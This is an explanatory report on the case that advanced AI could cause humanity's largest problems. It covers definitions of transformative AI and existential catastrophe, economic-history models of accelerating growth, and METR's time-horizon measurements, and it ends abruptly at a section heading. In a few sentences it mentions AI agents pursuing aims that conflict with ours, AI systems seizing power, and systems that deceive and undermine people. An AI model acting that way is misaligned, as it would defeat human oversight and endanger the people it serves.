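# How advanced AI could create the world's largest problems, and why the scale of the risk is hard to judge

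## The claim and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of demanding tasks. Some researchers argue that it could change civilisation as much as farming or industry did, and could do so in decades or less, rather than centuries or millennia. Much of the change might be welcome, such as new medicines and far greater wealth. The same researchers think advanced AI could also bring the largest problems humanity has faced, including extinction. Writing for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Qureshi (2026) makes this case in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* and concludes that the challenges of advanced AI are the most pressing in the world. She grants that there is no scientific consensus on the matter, unlike on climate change, and that many credible people think the risks are lower than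 she does.

### From ultraintelligent machines to transformative AI

The worry dates back to at least 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would one day find themselves "the inferior race" beside their machines. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes both in a timeline of early ideas. Much of the modern argument rests on a mechanism proposed by the mathematician I. J. Good.

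In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he also raised the possibility that humanity would become redundant. He considered it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates but is not in itself an objection to the mechanism.

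Later writers, including Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005, called the explosion "the singularity". By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, there was an institute with the stated aim of reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, planned to make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky, who worked there, coined the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. This defines AI by its effects, whereas Good had described his machine by its abilities. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, while stressing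 how uncertain any such forecast must be.

A grant-maker has reason to define AI by its impact, because it wants to know how many people a development would affect and how much, and a system's resemblance to a human mind doesn't settle that. An AI system without emotions or most human abilities would count as transformative if it could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments so well that science sped up as much as it did in the Scientific Revolution. A system with every human ability might not count if its cost or the law kept it out of use.

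The drawback is that nobody can inspect a system and see a revolution it has yet to cause. So Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which a system meets in any of these ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
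- It belongs to a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Only the jobs test measures ability alone. The other two depend on how history turns out. Karnofsky noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

AI with this ability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Qureshi uses the term for AI that can compete with people on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. Many others reserve it for AI that can do every cognitive task a person can, so two people who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive may only disagree about what the term means.

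It helps to distinguish AGI from transformative AI. The claim that AGI would transform society is open to doubt, but the same claim about transformative AI is true by definition, so it gives no reason to expect that a transformation will happen.

Muehlhauser argues in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers underestimate how big a transition on this scale would be, because people talk loosely of a "fourth industrial revolution" and usually mean something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

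In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2019 and later revised, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to clear up the confusion by separating three levels of change. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is, but at every level it is practically irreversible, meaning no group could undo it, however motivated and well resourced.

- *Narrowly transformative AI* would alter one domain for good, as nuclear weapons altered warfare.
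- *Transformative AI* would alter most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a pervasive rise in economic productivity would be one sign of it.
- *Radically transformative AI* would go far enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "*radically* transformative AI". Their plain "transformative" sets a lower bar. An executive who compares AI to electricity has not endorsed the claim that AI could create the world's largest problems. That claim requires Karnofsky's sense of "transformative AI", which this report uses from here on. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone caution that some people may doubt that even human-level AI would by itself change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They add that radical change might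 come without a milder stage first as a warning.

### Catastrophe, severity and scale

A transformation could be good or bad, so the argument uses separate terms for harm. *Severity* is how much harm an event does if it happens: how many people it hurts, how badly and for how long. *Scale* combines severity and probability. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly sorted risks by scope (how many people are at risk), intensity (how badly each would fare) and probability.

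A *catastrophe* is harm on a very large scale from which recovery is possible. Writers set different thresholds for that scale, so an estimate of the probability of catastrophe means little without a stated threshold. Goff (2025) reports one classification, by Turchin and Denkenberger, that sets the minimum for a global catastrophe at a billion deaths.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's original wording covers anything that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Torres (2015) quotes and criticises this wording in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*.

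Suppose a pandemic killed 100 million people, a little over 1% of everyone alive. The harm to the victims could hardly be worse. Because the survivors could rebuild, the pandemic would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. It would also fall short of the billion-death threshold for a global catastrophe, because that threshold is very high.

If one regime took over the whole world permanently and denied people any say in their future, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. This classification depends almost entirely on the regime being permanent. A dictatorship that fell after eighty years would be a catastrophe followed by a recovery, but nobody living under it in its tenth year could tell whether it would ever end. Evidence could more plausibly support a claim of *lock-in*, a weaker notion that means an outcome becomes very hard to reverse for generations or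 longer.

The dictatorship also shows that the definition involves value judgments. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether to define the term by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). If the regime could fall but almost certainly won't, then on one reading humanity has kept its potential, because a good future is still possible, but the expected value of the future has collapsed. Someone who thinks life under the regime would be tolerable may also deny that the loss compares with extinction, and more facts about the regime would not settle that disagreement.

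A decade of worldwide mass unemployment would harm a great many people, but less deeply than death or permanent subjection, and it would end, so it is not existential. It would quite possibly be a catastrophe if the threshold counts ruined lives, but probably not if it counts only deaths. It could still be a sign of transformative AI, since a system able to do most of the world's jobs would pass Karnofsky's jobs test. Qureshi treats unemployment as a serious possibility with severe consequences, but thinks that people who consider only unemployment miss the larger story.

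*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's scheme for sorting harms puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category, and that genocide by definition falls short of an existential risk. The objection has force if people read the categories as a ranking of how much each event matters. But people can also use the categories only to ask whether recovery is possible, and judge how much each event matters by its scale.

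The scale of a risk depends on its probability as well as its severity, so the less severe of two events can be the larger risk. For example, if we invent a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people and a 0.1% chance of human extinction, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive is 10 million for the pandemic and 8 million for extinction. But extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, and counting those lives makes extinction by far the larger risk. For this reason, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that on many theories of value, even a relatively small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount. Someone who rejects those theories can accept the same probabilities and still reject that conclusion.

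### Five premises

Qureshi builds her case from five claims:

1. AI could replace human labour in some of the fields that produce the most economic value.
2. Replacing that labour could set off the next radical transformation of society.
3. The transformation could be extremely fast, especially if AI systems speed up AI research itself.
4. A rapid transformation would raise major challenges, some of them existential.
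5. Work on those challenges is tractable but neglected: extra effort would help, and few people are making it.

They are connected by a view of economic history in which progress has always moved at the pace at which people could produce and apply new ideas. If AI can do the work that yields the ideas, that limit disappears, and because software is easy to copy, the supply of labour could grow very quickly. The claim about speed draws on Good's loop. The challenges Qureshi lists include AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little human direction) whose aims conflict with ours, small groups that gain unprecedented power, easier access to weapons such as engineered pathogens, war, and the arrival of a large population of AI systems whose own welfare might matter.

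The claims about labour, transformation and speed are empirical forecasts that will turn out to be true or false. "Most valuable" in these claims means most economically valuable, so a reader can accept them without committing to a moral view.

The claim about challenges involves both facts and values. Whether AI could help a small group hold power indefinitely is a question of fact, or at least a prediction. But deciding whether that outcome belongs in the same category as extinction requires a value judgment, and deciding how much weight an AI system's welfare deserves is largely a value judgment too.

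The claim about tractability and neglect is meant to support a conclusion about what people should do, even though it looks empirical because anyone can count the people who work on a problem. The reasoning, which Todd gives in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, is that an extra person has the greatest impact on problems that are big, solvable and neglected. Judging how big a problem is raises the earlier questions about whose lives to count.

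The argument also involves a judgement about risk. The first three premises are only about what *could* happen, so a reader might accept each one at low odds and arrive at a very small combined probability. Qureshi replies that the stakes justify preparing for a rapid transformation even if its chance is only about 10%. This is advice on how to act under uncertainty, so a more accurate forecast wouldn't prove it right or wrong.

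Some dangers don't depend on the premises about labour, transformation and speed. Malicious people could use AI to design a new pathogen or mount a sophisticated cyberattack even if most human jobs were safe. The AI would only need to be good at biology or at breaking into computers, without also being able to run a business. Qureshi adds that advanced systems could deceive and undermine people even if society were not broadly transformed.

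A little probability theory makes the structure clearer. Write C for an AI-caused catastrophe of any kind and T for a rapid transformation. Then

P(C) = P(T) × P(C given T) + P(not T) × P(C given not T).

Qureshi's point about weapons and deception is that C could happen without T, so the second product isn't zero. She also thinks C is more likely with T, because AI systems that already fill crucial roles in the economy are better placed to take power, and because automated research could produce weapons faster than defences. Suppose, for illustration, that T has a 10% chance, and that C has a 20% chance with T and a 1% chance without it. The overall chance of C is then 2.9%. For a sceptic who rules out T altogether, it falls to 1%, which is much lower but still a risk that few governments would ignore in any other field.

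That sceptic has still given up much of the original claim. The remaining dangers are a reason to work on pandemic defences, computer security and the honesty of particular AI systems. They give much weaker support to the idea that a single transition is the source of most of the world's largest problems. That idea requires the premises about labour, transformation and speed to hold.

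## What agriculture, cities and industry changed

Qureshi opens her essay for 80,000 Hours by imagining a band of hunter-gatherers 15,000 years ago who are told that people will one day build cities of millions, fly through the air and carry all human knowledge in their pockets. They couldn't picture what this meant, though all of it came true. She later imagines the same people suddenly living in crowded settlements, where diseases spread quickly and organised armies fight.

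The story shows that strangeness alone is a poor reason to dismiss a change as large as the one Qureshi expects from AI. Hunter-gatherers could have dismissed a prediction of cities for that reason, and they would have been wrong. But a false prediction would have sounded just as strange to them, so the story gives no reason to believe any particular one. It also compresses 15,000 years into one conversation, while the real changes took many generations. What we can infer about AI depends on how those changes happened and how they affected different people.

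### Farming and the first cities

Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and their technology improved extremely slowly for almost all of that time. Settled farming, draft animals, metalworking, writing and cities all date from roughly the last 10,000 years, according to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*. Farming began in the Middle East around 10,000 BC and later, independently, in several other parts of the world. Farmland feeds far more people than the same land used for hunting. Grain can also be stored, so farmers could feed people who did other work. Qureshi credits that specialisation with metalwork, writing and early systems of government.

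These changes were slow. The first cities grew up in Mesopotamia around 3500 BC, some 6,500 years after the first farmers, which is longer than the time from those cities to the present. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) dates the invention of writing to about 3200 BC. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer put the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, only 5 million in 5000 BC, 50 million by 1000 BC and 170 million by the year 1. These early figures are little better than guesses, but if they are roughly right, nobody alive in the first few thousand years of farming could have noticed that the world's population was growing.

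The best evidence on health comes from skeletons. In many regions, early farmers were shorter than foragers and had more decayed teeth. They also more often had defects in the tooth enamel, which form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth, and porous patches in the skull that many researchers link to anaemia. The pattern varies from place to place, and the bones are hard to interpret because lesions take time to form. A skeleton with lesions may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others before it could mark their bones. Even so, the most natural reading is that farming supported many more people, who in many places were typically less healthy than foragers.

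Crowding probably made infectious disease worse. Measles, for example, can't persist in an isolated band of a few dozen people, because it soon runs out of people to infect. Farmers also lived close to their animals and their own waste.

Rulers could tax stored grain, and raiders could steal it. People killed each other long before they farmed, but full granaries let kings keep armies in the field, which small bands couldn't do. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that the quality of life fell noticeably with the rise of agriculture and that more people came to live under intense hierarchy and even slavery, though he acknowledges that there is little data on living conditions before about 1700. Qureshi notes that some anthropologists think forager societies varied a lot and that some were large and hierarchical. Farming may therefore have done more to spread hierarchy than to create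 it.

### The Industrial Revolution

Industrialisation began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and took generations, whereas farming had taken millennia. In Kremer's table, the world's population rises from 720 million in 1750 to 1.2 billion in 1850 and 2.5 billion in 1950. Income per person changed even more abruptly. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) summarises the record: for thousands of years the average standard of living seems to have risen very little, although technology improved and population grew enormously. Then consumption per person shot up within two centuries. By Kremer's figures, income per person was growing by 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century, which doubles it in about 140 years, and by 2% a year at the end, which doubles it in about 35.

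In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Muehlhauser summarized recorded history in one sentence: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." For the chart described earlier, he wanted measures with decent scholarly estimates for the whole world going back thousands of years. He chose six: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, daily energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy.

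He called the findings personal guesses. The summary assumes that industry was the main cause of the break he saw between about 1800 and 1870, an assumption he described as common but debatable. The chart is good evidence that the change was enormous but weaker evidence that it was good, because he couldn't find the figures he wanted for happiness and global rates of slavery, and one of his six measures, war-making capacity, tracks how much people can destroy.

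The first people to live through the Industrial Revolution didn't obviously gain from it. In a 2022 post for the London School of Economics, Gallardo-Albarrán explains that rising material living standards did not necessarily bring better health or shorter working hours. He and de Jong applied a broader measure of welfare to England in the early decades of industry. According to the American think tank AIER, their work indicates that living standards stagnated and even fell somewhat between 1750 and 1800. Over the next fifty years, GDP per person rose by 32% and the broader measure by 39%.

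Economic historians still argue about how to judge the Industrial Revolution. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* explains that some blame the misery of early nineteenth-century workers on the thousands of years without industry that came before. They may be right about where the poverty came from, but industrial towns could still have been grim places to live for decades. Some harms also came much later and affected everyone. Qureshi points out that industry brought about climate change and laid the groundwork for nuclear weapons.

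### Kremer's loop

Large changes in the past give us little reason to expect another unless we can explain why they happened. Qureshi's argument relies on an explanation that Kremer derives from a few simple assumptions.

Suppose that a society's output Y depends on its technology A, its population p and a fixed amount of land, which we can set equal to 1:

Y = A × p^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Because α is less than 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Dividing output by the population, p, gives income per person, y = A × p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.

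Kremer then borrows an idea from Thomas Malthus. When income is above some level ȳ, which needn't be bare subsistence, the population grows, and when it is below that level the population shrinks. So the population settles at the size where income equals ȳ:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

A better plough raises A. People eat better for a while and more of their children survive, but the growing population brings income per person back down to ȳ. Better technology therefore increases the population without making people richer in the long run. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

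Ideas come in next. Once somebody has invented the wheel, everyone can use the design without using it up. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will have twice as many inventions, and all of them benefit everyone. So technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g × p, where g is research productivity per person.

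By the population equation, p grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)] × p.

More people have more ideas, which make it possible to support still more people, so the growth *rate* rises with the population. Under exponential growth, the rate stays constant.

The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Kremer's regressions put g/(1−α) at about half a percentage point a year for every billion people. A population of 100 million would then start out growing at 0.05% a year. Compare it with a population that begins at the same size and grows at 0.05% for ever:

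| Years from start | Growth rate proportional to population | Constant growth of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 200 million | 165 million |
| 1,500 | 400 million | 212 million |
| 1,750 | 800 million | 240 million |
| 1,875 | 1.6 billion | 255 million |
| 2,000 | infinite | 272 million |

Each doubling in the middle column takes half as long as the one before, so the total becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The two columns differ little for the first thousand years.

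Actual population growth was much less regular. Kremer estimates that there were 100 million people in 500 BC, so on this schedule the population would have become infinite around AD 1500, when it was about 425 million. He attributes much of the unevenness to shocks such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. He still finds that growth accelerated over long periods, from less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC to 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s the rate had reached 2%.

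In 1960, three electrical engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, extended a curve of this kind and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. He argues that the population could not keep following the curve, because technology eventually improved faster than people could have children. Incomes rose, and richer parents chose smaller families. The loop broke because more wealth no longer led to more people, which is why economists who model AI labour ask whether copies of software could take the place of those additional people.

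Kremer's most ingenious evidence compares isolated regions instead of relying on a long time series. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If more people means more ideas, larger landmasses should have had better technology by the time Columbus began to reconnect them, and they did. In 1500 Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas, with cities, farms and elaborate calendars, had about 0.4. Australia had hunter-gatherers and about 0.03. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

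Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the chance of five places falling into this order would be 1 in 120. That assumes nothing else varied with size, but a larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which may have mattered more than the number of inventors. The model also fits the exact numbers less well than the ranking. When Kremer sets it to match the Old World, it predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the density he estimates. This match also requires population to boost growth more than six times as strongly as in his regressions.

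### One curve or several jumps

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) describes the same history as a sequence of three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate until a much faster mode takes over. Hanson works with total output, but Kremer's population figures illustrate the size of the steps. At Kremer's rate for the foraging era, the population would have needed about 95,000 years to double. Between 10,000 BC and the year 1 it doubled about every 1,900 years, and at the rate of the 1960s it would double in 35 years.

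Kremer's equation suggests that growth is a single process that speeds up by itself. In Hanson's account, each acceleration requires something new, and no smooth trend leads up to it.

Both may be reading too much into the numbers. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the available datasets, including archaeological ones he thought economists hadn't used before. He concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that the rise continued an older trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier.

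The datasets aren't much of a check on one another, because many scholars drew on the same source, McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas of world population. Kremer took most of his figures before 1920 from it. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on it for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Hanson got his output series from the economist Brad DeLong, who got his population figures from Kremer. In *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (1998), DeLong filled in income per person before 1820 for one version of the series by assuming a constant relationship between income per person and population growth. Hanson's curves for ancient "output" may therefore partly reflect that assumption.

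An error in one population estimate can also make the acceleration almost disappear. Suppose the population in the year 1 was 255 million, 50% more than the estimate of 170 million. An error that large is quite possible, because hardly anyone took a census then. Growth would be 0.042% a year before that date and 0.047% a year from then to 1600, so the rate would barely rise instead of doubling as it does in Kremer's figures.

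Kremer addressed doubts about the data by repeating his analysis with three other sets of population estimates, which gave similar results. He also argued that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because his theory predicts slow growth when populations are small, and an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high. That argument doesn't help much if everyone has copied the same mistake.

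David Roodman, who modelled long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, had a different objection to Garfinkel's post, which was that it mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, as Kremer found. In his reply, Roodman writes the growth rate as s × y^B, where y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0, and Kremer's finding corresponds to a B of 1, but Roodman argued that any value above 0 eventually leads to a singularity. He estimates that B is about 0.55 for the world economy since 10,000 BC, so an economy ten times larger grows about three and a half times as fast.

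Garfinkel accepted that this was the more important question. When he fitted a similar equation to population data up to 1700, he got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes both steady exponential growth and quite a lot of acceleration, so we can't tell from the premodern figures which occurred. Roodman admitted that when he fitted his smooth curve to the data before 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of an economy as large as the one in 1820, so the Industrial Revolution looks a bit like a jump.

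Paul Christiano, an AI researcher commenting under the same post, agreed that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration because he thought it was simpler and fit the data after 1500 better. Three exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one curve, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong. He also suspected that people believe in separate revolutions mainly because of "growth folklore", which is hardly better evidence than the numbers Garfinkel had rejected. Karnofsky relies on the accelerating pattern in his writing about AI, but in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* he calls it only a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit.

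Explaining past growth as a series of jumps does not necessarily lead to more conservative forecasts. Each of Hanson's growth modes was much faster than the last, and he extrapolated to a next mode in which the economy doubles in days or weeks. Roodman observes that another jump on the same pattern would cut the doubling time to seconds, which would be something like a singularity. Garfinkel's critique does undermine the idea that growth was already on course to explode. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, anyone who expects another has to explain what would cause it. AI is a possible cause, but the case for it needs its own argument.

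### Coal, wages and institutions

There are also other explanations of the Industrial Revolution besides Kremer's. Garfinkel describes one from the economic historian Robert Allen, in which expanding trade made England prosperous and pushed wages unusually high. This gave employers a strong reason to buy labour-saving machines, and they had huge reserves of cheap coal to run them. Trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and count. Together these conditions made it worthwhile to develop steam power and, later, organised research. The same machines might not have been worth building in a poor, crowded country where labour cost almost nothing.

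On this account, a large population may even be a hindrance, since crowding keeps wages low. Garfinkel adds that much premodern growth probably came from things other than invention, such as clearing land and spreading existing crops. Potatoes and maize from the Americas, for instance, may explain much of the population surge after 1500.

Kremer allowed for some of this. He wrote that Belgium, despite having fewer people, was richer than Zaire because its institutions and its people's skills let it use technology from elsewhere. He also accepted that research productivity varies with institutions, and that it may have risen around 1800. He claimed that over a long enough period these differences average out and the effect of population becomes visible. But the Industrial Revolution was a single episode, so the differences can't average out within it.

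The disagreement bears directly on AI. If ideas come mainly from the number of minds working on them, millions of AI researchers should speed up progress a great deal. If progress also depends on what is profitable to build, whether courts protect investors and whether the public tolerates change, those millions might produce designs that nobody uses. Qureshi lists this among the objections to her view, and replies that new technology probably played at least some important role in past transitions. That is surely true, but her argument depends on the stronger claim that extra labour and ideas would be enough to set off the next transition.

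### Which precedent fits AI

Even with perfect data, there would be only two transitions on this scale, or three if the rise of cities counts separately from farming. With so few cases, any estimate of the probability of another depends largely on the method chosen. Farming and industry both arose within the last 12,000 years, which implies a less than 1% chance of such a transition in any fifty-year period. Christiano prefers to count by doublings of output, because a larger economy does more in a year. Population, which can stand in for output, has doubled about eleven times since 10,000 BC, so two transitions give a chance of about 18% per doubling. The latest doubling took a little under fifty years, so the two estimates cover similar periods, but the second is more than twenty times higher and neither deserves much trust.

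Predicted dates have been no more reliable. The engineers' curve ended in 2026. Two years before his paper on growth modes, Hanson (1998) used a different model in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* and put the shift to explosive growth roughly 150 years away.

Makrehchi takes a more reassuring lesson from history. He reviews writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the exchange of species and diseases after 1492, industry, nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds that societies eventually absorbed each of them into new norms and institutions. They did, but "absorbed" understates the harm after 1492, when epidemics and conquest killed a large part of the population of the Americas. The historical record is also a biased sample, because a transition that ended in human extinction would have left nobody to write about it. Makrehchi doesn't rely entirely on the pattern. He thinks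 AI resembles nuclear technology in its risks, the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and personal computing in the way it spreads, and he expects societies to be able to govern its typical effects but perhaps not its most extreme ones.

Even allowing for these objections, the basic conditions of human life can change beyond recognition, and they have done so more than once. People who live through such a change can end up worse off, sometimes for generations, even when their distant descendants are glad it happened. The future therefore need not resemble the recent past. But these earlier changes don't tell us when an AI transformation would happen or how fast it would be. Because humanity came through both transitions, we can't use them to estimate the probability of catastrophe either.

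Electricity and the computer may be better comparisons for AI than farming and industry. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them in almost every part of the economy. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI is becoming another. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly, because practical obstacles slow their use. If AI spreads this way, society would face large changes but have decades to adjust to them. Garfinkel thinks farming and industry become the closest precedents only if AI replaces human labour in most fields. We cannot determine from economic history whether AI can do that.

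## Whether AI could do most economically valuable work

Qureshi's first premise is that AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields. Earlier machines also replaced labour, but people usually weren't short of work for long. The premise therefore depends on AI differing from those machines, and the case of bank tellers helps show how.

### What saved the bank tellers

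The number of bank tellers in the United States rose after cash machines spread in the 1990s, though many people had expected the machines to put tellers out of work. According to the economist James Bessen, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, cash machines cut the number of tellers an average city branch needed from about 21 to about 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, helped by deregulation. The number of branches had to grow by more than 60% to make up for the 38% cut in tellers per branch. Bessen added that this pattern might eventually change, and the number of US tellers has fallen since about 2010 as customers took to banking online and by phone.

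The cash machine did only one of a teller's tasks, so a bank that opened a new branch still had to hire people for the others. 80,000 Hours imagines a cash machine that could also manage the bank's IT systems, contribute to company strategy and give customers financial advice, mostly without help and for less than the staff cost. Cheaper banking might still lead banks to expand, but they could expand by installing more machines instead of hiring people. AI could replace workers in this way without being brilliant at any one task. It would have to do the tasks that displaced workers would otherwise move to, including tasks that don't exist yet, for less than the workers cost.

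### Comparative advantage

Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that people would keep working even if AI were better at everything. He bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the job that requires giving up the least other work.

Suppose a firm has one AI system and one employee. In an hour, the AI can review 60 contracts or answer 30 phone calls, while the employee can review one contract or answer six calls. Six calls come in every hour. If the AI answers them, it spends twelve minutes on them and reviews only 48 contracts, but if the employee answers them, the AI can review all 60. The employee's hour is worth twelve contracts to the firm, so if each contract earns $5, the firm would pay up to $60 for that hour.

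That $60 comes entirely from the shortage of AI time. If the firm can run a second copy of the AI for $2 an hour, having the AI answer six calls costs 40 cents. The employee still has a comparative advantage in answering calls, but the firm would hire her only for less than 40 cents an hour. Comparative advantage gives people useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

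80,000 Hours similarly replies that AI workers may be so easy to copy that nobody has to save them for the tasks they do best. How soon that happens depends on hardware. The research group Epoch estimated in October 2025 that companies such as OpenAI had enough hardware to run about seven million "digital workers" on the tasks AI was good at, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. Near the bottom of that range, AI time would stay scarce, and wages could hold up for a while. But Epoch also found in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an hour of AI work that costs $16 now would cost $2 in two years.

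The premise could hold even if Tabarrok is right, because his argument is about whether people have jobs and the premise is about what AI can do. If people answered the phones while AI did the research, engineering and management, AI would already have replaced human labour in the most valuable fields.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of how close AI is to doing such work comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out how long a task could be before a model failed half the time. That length, measured in human working time, is the model's 50% *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster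 than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

METR usually runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. It isn't quite a coin toss on each task, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

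| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

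The first four estimates are from METR (2026), which corrected a statistical mistake in its method a few weeks after publishing them. The last is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The horizon had doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but by METR's January figures, the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard. In May 2026, when METR's 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter. On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

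Those two numbers determine the curve for GPT-5, with b at about 0.8. If the same curve held at much higher reliability, which nobody has tested, GPT-5's horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends look alike. If horizons at all three levels doubled every four months, 80% reliability at a given task length would arrive about ten months after 50% reliability, and 99% nearly three years after 50%. The problem Marcus raises would delay the automation of demanding work without ruling it out, unless the trend stops first.

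Equal multiples of task length on the chart also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress after GPT-4 look less impressive, but the later progress from one hour to many hours was on the harder part of the scale.

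### Where the measurement breaks down

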